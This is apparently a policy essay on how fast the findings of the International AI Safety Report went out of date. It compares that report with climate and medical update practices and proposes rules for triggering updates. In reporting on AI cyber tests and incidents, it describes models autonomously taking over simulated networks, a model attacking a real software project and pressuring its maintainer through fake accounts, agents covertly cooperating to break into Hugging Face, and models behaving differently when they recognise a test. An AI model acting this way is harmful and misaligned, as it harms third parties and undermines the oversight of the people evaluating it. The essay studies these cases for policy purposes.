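| AI can't reliably carry out long cyberattacks alone | 3 February 2026 | 12 successes in 12 on a hardened simulated network, December 2026 | 301 days | False in simulations |
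| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | 3 February 2026 | A model attacked a real software project during a test, details published October 2026 | about 8 months | Misleading |
| Models increasingly recognise tests | 3 February 2026 | Newer models mentioned being tested more often, October 2026 | about 8 months | Stands |
| Open-weight models are less than a year behind | 25 November 2025 | About three months behind, December 2026 | 373 days | Imprecise |
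| At least 12 companies have safety frameworks, most of them voluntary | 25 November 2025 | More US states require them, July 2026 | about 8 months | Imprecise |
| AI has had no effect on overall employment | 3 February 2026 | Still no clear overall effect, October 2026 | about 8 months | Stands |
| Evidence that AI helps novices with biological weapons is mixed | 3 February 2026 | No significant help in a trial of 153 novices, February 2026 | under a month | Stands |

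Later evidence has made four of the ten findings out of date, all within ten months of publication. The other six still hold, so it is too early to calculate the median time a finding stays accurate.

The programming score was already out of date when it was published, but a rise from 60% to 70% is well short of the medical threshold of a 50% change. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. It is therefore hard to measure meaningfully how the 60% figure has changed since then.

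The evidence on time horizons comes from a simulated attack that the UK AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, estimates would take a person 20 hours. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026. One attack isn't equivalent to METR's 170 varied tasks, and the model may be unusually good at hacking. Still, if the two-hour horizon of August 2025 had kept doubling every 130 days, it would have reached only about nine hours by then.

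The mathematics forecast went out of date even faster. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI only an even chance of reaching 75% on the test by 2030, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed that by June 2026. This doesn't prove an even-odds forecast false, but anyone who planned around 2030 expected the result years too late. Epoch AI's corrections to the test may explain part of the difference, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same problems.

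The finding on the gap between open-weight and closed models is the hardest to grade. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the gap was less than a year, which is true of both figures. But a caption in the February edition puts it at about a year, and a government that planned on a year to prepare would be badly wrong if the gap is really three months.

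The safety framework count of "at least 12" is a minimum, so later growth can't make it false. The bigger change is legal, as California's requirement to publish a framework took effect in January 2026 and Illinois followed with a similar law in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Both laws continue a trend that Bengio and colleagues had already noted, in which a few jurisdictions were turning voluntary practices into law.

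The employment finding has held up best. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose earlier study the First Key Update cites, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This strengthens the warning about young workers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in permanent hiring in France, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

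The evidence on how much AI helps people with biology work was mixed in February and became a little more mixed afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cited one recent study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for weapons work, and older studies that found little or no effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) then reported a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Those who had AI's help did not complete a core set of tasks significantly more often than those who didn't.

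### The cyberattack finding

The February edition states that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". Bengio and colleagues cite studies up to late 2025 in which agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and couldn't recover from simple errors without human help. In the most automated real intrusion they knew of, which an AI developer reported in November 2025, AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decisions. The statement was a fair summary of the evidence before December 2025.

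The April 2026 test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The AI Security Institute had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

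The result was public by 14 April, when Willison (2026) linked to it, so it appeared at most 70 days after the edition. The finding was still literally true, because succeeding 3 times in 10 isn't reliable. But an attacker may not need reliability. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real defenders might notice the first failure and close the way in, which would lower that figure. Even so, an official who read "cannot reliably" as "not yet a serious worry" was already mistaken in April.

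Later tests removed some of the doubt:

| Month | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
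| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. Progress also extended beyond Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks.

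AI's cyber capabilities grew faster than the institute estimated. In November 2025, it put their doubling time at eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over the 301 days between the edition and the December results, capabilities would grow by a factor of about 2.4 at the slower rate and about 4.3 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend.

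Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones, in which the model attacked a network built to be vulnerable. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had been through a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in, so the model had to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains.

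Twelve successes in a row are enough to call the performance reliable in this setting. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions still favoured the attacker. No security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public version. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in another test, on real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, which is a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 but leaves more than 60% unsolved.

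The missing safeguards may matter less than they seem to, because users can remove safeguards from open-weight models. If those models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's could be available around mid-2027. The lack of defenders is a more important limitation, because a real company may notice an intruder long before the attack is complete.

Simulations also can't test the edition's separate statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The closest evidence comes from July 2026, when another test by the institute went wrong. Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and no cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Nobody had asked the model to attack that project, but the attack failed,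 so it doesn't show that AI can complete one.

The finding seems to have become misleading by mid-April and false about undefended simulated networks by December, but nobody has yet shown that it is false about well-defended real ones. The writers could hardly have foreseen this. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute itself had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer".

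The team could have reported the change in an early June update that included the April and May results, in time for the US restrictions on Anthropic's models on 12 June. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

### Do current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control?

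Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The February executive summary says current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Bengio and colleagues explain that a system would need the combined ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help, hide what it was doing from the people overseeing it, and keep running when they tried to shut it down.

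The International AI Safety Report described agents that "reliably fail on longer tasks" and lose track of their progress. Evidence from 2026 weakens that finding, because a model took over a hardened network in 12 out of 12 runs. But the quickest of those runs lasted about five hours, and a system that escaped human control might have to avoid mistakes for months while people actively looked for it.

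The edition's examples of deception mostly come from laboratories, where models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In the July incident, a model used a more practical kind of deception on the open internet, creating fake accounts to influence a real person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's later replay of the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

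This is evidence about what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Bengio and colleagues list three separate conditions for loss of control: the capability, the tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the system enough access to cause harm. In July, the testers supplied that access. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they would behave as well outside a test.

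None of this evidence shows that a model can keep itself running. In the studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, models couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. A model that can break into a company network might not need to rent servers. That worry is reasonable, but neither the network tests nor the July incident was a test of whether a model would copy itself to stolen machines and survive there.

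The statement isn't false on current evidence, and calling it "misleading" is a judgement about its confidence. It was made without qualification and depended on several abilities being absent, but by December there had been clear progress on one of them. "Probably still lack the full combination" would be a better description. Shojania and colleagues rate medical conclusions on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" through "uncertain" to "definitely ineffective". The revised wording would be a move of one step on that scale, which they count as a major change. They count two steps as an opposite conclusion.

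### Capabilities aged faster than social effects

All four overtaken findings concern what AI systems can do. The findings on employment and on help for novices, which depend on people as well as AI, both stayed accurate. Ten findings are too few to prove that this pattern holds generally, but there is good reason to expect it. A developer can release a much better model overnight, whereas employers take years to reorganise their work, and a novice with a better model still has to learn to handle laboratory equipment.

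A finding may also survive because nobody has tested it against the latest systems. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute published its cyber results within about a week. By contrast, the novices in the biology trial used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. The trial can't show how much a novice would gain from the models of December 2026. In the table, "stands" means only that no later evidence has overturned the finding.

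Some subjects need updates more often than others. Cybersecurity and long autonomous tasks changed enough between February and May 2026 to justify an update by early summer and another by December. The finding on loss of control should be reviewed at the same time, because it depends on the same abilities. The size of the open-weight gap can be updated in one sentence, which a government can use to see how long it has before anyone can download capabilities that only a few companies offer today.

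Updates on employment can probably wait for the full edition, unless a large study reverses the current findings. More frequent updates would mostly repeat that researchers don't yet know the effects. Stating which models and months each study covers would help more, because readers could see how much has happened since.

Research on medical reviews supports treating subjects differently. Shojania and colleagues found that reviews on cardiovascular topics needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and that reviews whose original studies disagreed with one another went out of date at about twice the usual rate. If the same holds for AI, the findings on employment and biology need closer monitoring than their accuracy so far suggests, because the underlying studies conflict in both areas.

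### Doubts about the test

Anyone who picks ten findings in December 2026 already knows which ones have failed and is more likely to remember dramatic failures than findings that held up, so the selection in the table may be biased toward failures. The medical researchers avoided much of this problem by taking reviews from a fixed index and testing each review's stated main outcomes. The four out of ten in the table therefore can't be compared with their first-year figure of 15%, and it isn't an estimate of how much of the edition is out of date.

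The five key points that open the section on cyberattacks are a fairer sample, because the writers chose them themselves. Although this section aged worst, later tests overturned only one of the five, the point that AI couldn't carry out attacks autonomously, which is also the one an official would most want to know about. Three others have held up: AI is skilled at finding vulnerabilities, it continues to improve, and it is difficult to restrict attackers without hampering defenders. The remaining point is that nobody could tell whether AI had increased the overall scale of attacks, which is a question about causes that no simulation can settle.

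Some statements, such as the four OECD scenarios for progress by 2030, are so cautious that no later evidence could contradict them. The table leaves them out because counting them as still accurate would reward vagueness. All three findings that it marks as standing could have been proved wrong. A clear fall in total employment would have overturned one, and a trial in which novices did far better with AI would have overturned another.

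Hedged statements can also be overtaken. On the medical scale, moving from "uncertain" to "definitely effective" counts as an opposite conclusion, because a doctor who had no basis for using a treatment now has a strong one. The same rule could apply to the edition's statement that it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. If good evidence settled the question, the statement would be overtaken even though it was honest when the team wrote it. Shojania and colleagues also treat "promising", "possibly" and "probably" as the same step, so that a change in a writer's style doesn't look like a change in the evidence.

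A defender of the series could reply that a synthesis is valuable for its lasting judgements rather than its test scores. Two examples are that test scores often overstate how useful a system is at work, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Those judgements have held up, and the July incident made the second look more important. They would also have prepared a reader in February for the later news better than the individual scores would.

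Officials use the edition partly to find out what AI can do now, and its writers encourage this by calling it an "up-to-date" assessment in the introduction. They concede in the chapter on capabilities, however, that such reviews are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Statements likely to last also appear alongside ones that may soon be outdated, in the same confident tone. For example, the heading "Even with AI assistance, humans remain in the loop for cyberattacks" in the February edition gives no indication that it might hold for only a few months.

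## Other ways of keeping a scientific assessment current

Several findings that went out of date in 2026 depended on a number that someone could have updated without rewriting the surrounding text. Climate scientists update their main numbers this way every year. Medical researchers keep some reviews permanently open to revision, and the UN has a new panel that can publish on a subject whenever it sees a need.

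### Climate: a long report and a yearly set of numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, takes far longer to produce a report than Bengio's team does. Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors. The authors write one draft for outside experts to review and a second for both experts and governments to review. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 review comments. The IPCC doesn't pay its authors, who spend years on a report.

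Each IPCC report has a published cut-off date for literature. The 2021 report on the physical science could cite only journal papers accepted by 31 January, and it came out on 9 August, a lag of 190 days. The previous one dated from September 2013. By the formula used above for AI, the newest evidence in that report was on average about four and a half years old.

Since 2023, a separate group has published a yearly paper to fill the gap between IPCC assessments. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) updates twelve sets of indicators, from greenhouse gas emissions to sea level, and closely follows the methods of the last IPCC assessment. It estimates that human-induced warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade. It does not reproduce the IPCC's much wider assessment or consider fundamentally different approaches, so the work is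 small enough to do every year.

Most of their data ran to the end of 2025, though the full emissions figures stopped at 2024. They submitted the paper on 14 April 2026, and the journal opened it for discussion on 23 April, accepted a revised version on 2 June and published it on 11 June. Publication came 162 days after the end of 2025, but the draft was open for discussion for the last 49 of those days. The data also came out separately as *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), which has its own version number and is dated four days after the paper.

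It still takes a lot of work. More than 70 scientists from 56 institutions contributed this year, according to EU Reporter, and the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service has contracted the production since 2026. Forster and colleagues warn that political and funding decisions threaten the measurements they depend on.

With a lag of 162 days and a year between papers, the newest evidence is on average about 345 days old. That is older than the 240 days of the first International AI Safety Report, but it hardly matters because human-induced warming rises by less than 0.03 °C in that time. At 2025 rates, the time horizon of AI agents would grow by a factor of three to six over the same period, so a similar paper on AI would have to come out several times a year to be as useful.

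It would also need measures that last. Researchers have estimated warming against the same nineteenth-century baseline for decades, but AI tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs, reports that the best models now answer about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, up from 36% in 2023. That leaves little room to measure further progress. The time horizon is a better candidate because it is measured in human working time, which has no maximum, although researchers have to keep building longer tasks.

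The climate group's way of handling differences between data sources would transfer more easily. Forster and colleagues use a different database from the IPCC's for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and they explain that only the replacement has an estimate for the latest year. They also print competing totals side by side. Global emissions in 2023 were 56.3 billion tonnes by the IPCC's method but 45.7 billion by countries' own accounts, mainly because the two treat forests and other land differently. The First Key Update could have done the same with Epoch AI's and OpenAI's programming scores.

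### Medicine: reviews that stay open

Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review in 2014. The team sets its question and methods in advance, as in an ordinary review, but then repeats its search for new studies on a schedule, often monthly. Reviewers screen the results and add the relevant studies to the analysis. If the new evidence could change the conclusion or how certain it is, the team publishes a new version. Otherwise, it can just update the date of the last search so that readers know when the team last checked.

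A living review takes permanent staff, so the usual advice is to maintain one only if the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence leaves it uncertain, and new studies are likely to appear.

COVID-19 met all three conditions, and the results were mixed. Steve McDonald and colleagues checked about 250 reviews from the first year of the pandemic in *Are COVID-19 systematic reviews up to date and can we tell?* (2023). The typical review took about three months from its last search to publication, compared with more than eight months for reviews on other subjects. The few rapid or living reviews in the sample were no faster than the rest. Many abstracts didn't give a search date, so a doctor who read only the abstract couldn't tell how old the evidence was.

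Updates to the *BMJ*'s living review of COVID-19 drugs slowed as the evidence grew, because every new trial took time to check. The review covered 23 trials in July 2020, 196 by April 2021 and 463 in the next version. The first four versions appeared within about nine months, but the fifth came more than eight months after the fourth.

The World Health Organization based its living treatment guidelines on work of this kind. On 16 June 2020, a large British trial reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. The UK approved the drug for this use the same day. The WHO recommended steroids for such patients on 2 September, 78 days later, after experts had pooled the result with those of other trials. The British government had acted on one good trial run by its own researchers, but countries without such researchers had more reason to wait for the WHO.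 The WHO also changed its advice on remdesivir. In November 2020 it advised against the drug for hospital patients, but in April 2022, after a new trial had shown a benefit, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk.

A living review would be a poor fit for most of the International AI Safety Report because it pools studies that address the same question in roughly the same way. Unlike trials of dexamethasone, which all test the same drug, two studies of "AI agents" a year apart test different products, and an average of their results would describe neither. Companies produce much of the evidence in both medicine and AI, but regulators require drug companies to register trials and hand over data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI has no equivalent of the independent assessment that exists for medicines and aircraft, and that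 government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share.

Living reviews would suit a few narrow questions. Whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology is important and unsettled, and researchers will probably run more trials like the one with 153 participants. Employment among young workers in jobs that AI affects heavily is also important and unsettled, and more research on it is likely. A small team could maintain a living review on each question, provided that it reported results separately for each generation of models. For other topics, the most useful practice to borrow from living reviews is stating the date of the last search.

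### The UN panel's yearly report and thematic briefs

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They must produce one summary report a year, which can't prescribe policy, and may add thematic briefs. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Military uses of AI are outside the panel's mandate.

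The members first met in March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By then they had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Their account of the process doesn't give an evidence cut-off, but the references include a news story dated 1 June, so the lag was at most 30 days. That is about half the lag of either full edition of the International AI Safety Report.

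To publish quickly, the members left wider consultation with outside experts for later and settled for a text that represents their "broad consensus", so no member has to agree with every point. Small errors also suggest haste. The chart of test scores has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May, and the reference list contains the same study of flattering chatbots twice in a row.

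The next annual report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. It will be the panel's first comprehensive report, according to a press release from the panel (2026). If the lag stays at a month, the newest evidence in the preliminary report will average about six months old until the next report replaces it. A comprehensive report with outside review will probably take longer to finish.

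The panel's funding is less certain than its schedule. The UN General Assembly told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Governments may decide whether to continue the arrangement when they review the UN's wider digital agreement at the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027.

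#### Who covers what

In principle, the two bodies divide the work sensibly. Bengio and colleagues cover only risks at the frontier of AI, while the UN panel also covers health, farming, languages, children's rights and the environment. But the UN panel's preliminary report goes into much less depth. It covers security, systems and the environment together in about three pages, while the International AI Safety Report spends about seven on cyberattacks alone.

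In practice, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel overlap in subject matter and people. Bengio leads the report and co-leads the panel, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are panel members and senior advisers to the report. The panel repeatedly cites the report's February edition, including for the claim that the panel's subject involves an evidence dilemma. A government that reads both may overestimate how independent their assessments are.

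The UN panel's starting point for FrontierMath is a best score of 19% in January 2025, nearly double the figure that Bengio and colleagues had given for the start of that year. Epoch AI's corrections to the test may explain some of the difference, but the two bodies could easily agree on one set of figures.

The UN panel has wider political reach. Its members include two Americans, two Chinese scientists and a Russian, although none of them represents a government, while the second International AI Safety Report had no American nominee. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, former UN negotiator for developing countries Tony Oweke argues that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose their authority if they can't balance the two. A fast report from 40 respected scientists has plenty of scientific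 credibility, but it is harder to predict whether governments will treat it as their own.

### Publishing when a finding fails

All these designs except the living review mostly follow a calendar, and AI companies don't release models to suit it. The alternative is to publish when something important turns out to be wrong. A workable rule might have four parts:

1. When an edition comes out, the writers list its key findings and state what kind of result would overturn each one.
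2. Somebody checks the list every month and publishes the date of the check, even if nothing has changed.
3. If new evidence makes a finding false or misleading, the team publishes a short update within 30 days. Someone other than the developer must have produced or repeated that evidence.
4. Updates are at least 90 days apart, so that a busy spring doesn't produce five of them.

The third part includes outside confirmation because surprising scores trigger the rule, and these are more likely than ordinary scores to be too high.

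#### The rule applied to o3

Without the requirement for outside confirmation, OpenAI's announcement on 20 December 2024 would have triggered an update by 19 January. That update would have included a FrontierMath score more than twice as high as the one Epoch AI later measured for the released model.

With the requirement, the rule would probably not have applied in December. ARC Prize had measured one score itself, but that didn't settle the dispute about whether AI can reason, and the edition's statements about current abilities didn't cover unreleased models. The rule would have applied on 18 April 2025, when Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, because solving a tenth of FrontierMath goes beyond textbook problems. An update would have been due by 18 May, 150 days before the First Key Update.

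This rule would have served readers in the summer of 2025 well, but delegates in Paris would have heard nothing about o3 from the series, so it can't replace the Chair's note. A developer's own result should lead to a short provisional notice, followed by an update after the outside test.

#### The rule applied to the cyber results of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's first results on Claude Mythos Preview were public by 14 April 2026. They made the February finding on cyberattacks misleading, though not yet false. An update would have been due by 14 May, nearly a month before the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. On the day of the restrictions, the series' newest evidence on cyberattacks would have been at most 59 days old instead of 193.

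A stricter rule that applied only to findings that had become false might not have produced anything until the institute published its results for the hardened network on 1 December, 231 days after the first results. The word "misleading" therefore makes a difference of more than seven months, but somebody has to judge whether it applies, and a cautious Chair could always wait for one more test.

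The institute that ran these tests also houses most of the secretariat. It is independent of the companies, as the rule requires, but a government that disliked an update could say that the staff had promoted their colleagues' work. Asking two senior advisers from outside the UK to confirm each decision would answer most of that complaint, though it would add a few days.

#### A real example

The UN panel has already published something close to an event-triggered update. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, seven to twelve weeks later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a thematic brief on the incident. The panel's members released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the UN had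 no power to review or approve the findings.

In the announcement, Bengio says that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are much the same conditions as in the February edition of the International AI Safety Report. The most direct official follow-up to that edition's finding on loss of control therefore came from another body, also under Bengio, and someone who read only the report would have missed it.

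The brief distinguishes what happened in one incident from what more capable agents might do. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. A brief on a single subject has room for these distinctions, unlike a headline number.

The calendar still influenced the timing, because the brief came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Briefs can also be issued without an incident to prompt them. In November 2026, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a web page of the UN's innovation network (UNIN), presented a new brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. The brief concludes, among other things, that a country can build useful capacity without developing the most advanced models.

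### Speed, backing and the case for unofficial trackers

| Design | Publication lag | Interval | Who checks it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC report on physical science, 2021 | 190 days | nearly 8 years | outside experts, then governments line by line | years of unpaid work by 234 authors |
| Indicators of Global Climate Change, 2026 | 162 days | 1 year | journal referees, with an open draft | yearly work by more than 70 scientists |
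| Living reviews of COVID-19 | about 3 months | a few weeks to more than 8 months | journal referees | permanent searching and screening |
| UN panel's preliminary report | at most 30 days | about 10 months | the 40 members | more than 60 meetings in three months |
| Event-triggered update (proposed) | 30 days or less | irregular, at least 90 days | a few outside specialists | monthly checks |

A document takes longer the more of it governments have to approve. The IPCC benefits from this approval because a delegate who has agreed to every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it later. But the wait makes sense only if the summary is still true when it appears. A 190-day review would have delayed the cyber findings of April 2026 until late October, and by then the discussion had moved on to two more rounds of results and a presidential task force on AI.

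Publishing the draft during review, as the climate group's journal does, would avoid some of this trade-off. Officials could read a Key Update on the first day of review, clearly marked as unreviewed, while the Expert Advisory Panel commented on it. Journalists would quote the draft, and some governments would object to that. But the finished January 2025 edition already included unreviewed pages by Bengio on o3.

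A more radical option is for official bodies to leave the newest results to others. Epoch AI published its own test of o3 two days after the model's release. Newsletters are nearly as quick. On 18 August, 34 days before the UN brief, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported further details of the Hugging Face attack. No panel of governments will match that speed, and the official reports already depend on these trackers. The UN panel's chart of test scores uses Epoch AI's data, as did the programming chart in the First Key Update.

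Errors also do less harm to trackers. When Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, it published a second version. Finding similar errors in a document backed by 30 governments would have caused a small scandal, and fear of that encourages wording too vague for later evidence to contradict. Leaving the scores to trackers would give the report's writers more time for work that trackers don't do, such as weighing conflicting studies of employment.

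One objection to relying on trackers is that somebody has to know which ones to trust. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. An official in such a country can't tell a careful test from a careless one, or know that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Trackers also follow what is easy to count, such as how often a model takes over a network. They aren't meant to show a minister which sentences in the February edition no longer hold.

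It would probably make sense to update numbers and judgements separately. An edition could list a tracker and its funder beside each score, and refer readers to the tracker for the current figure. The official team would then publish between editions only when a judgement had changed, as the judgement on cyberattacks did in the spring of 2026. On the evidence so far, that would have meant one or two short updates a year, which would not have needed to report scores on benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam.
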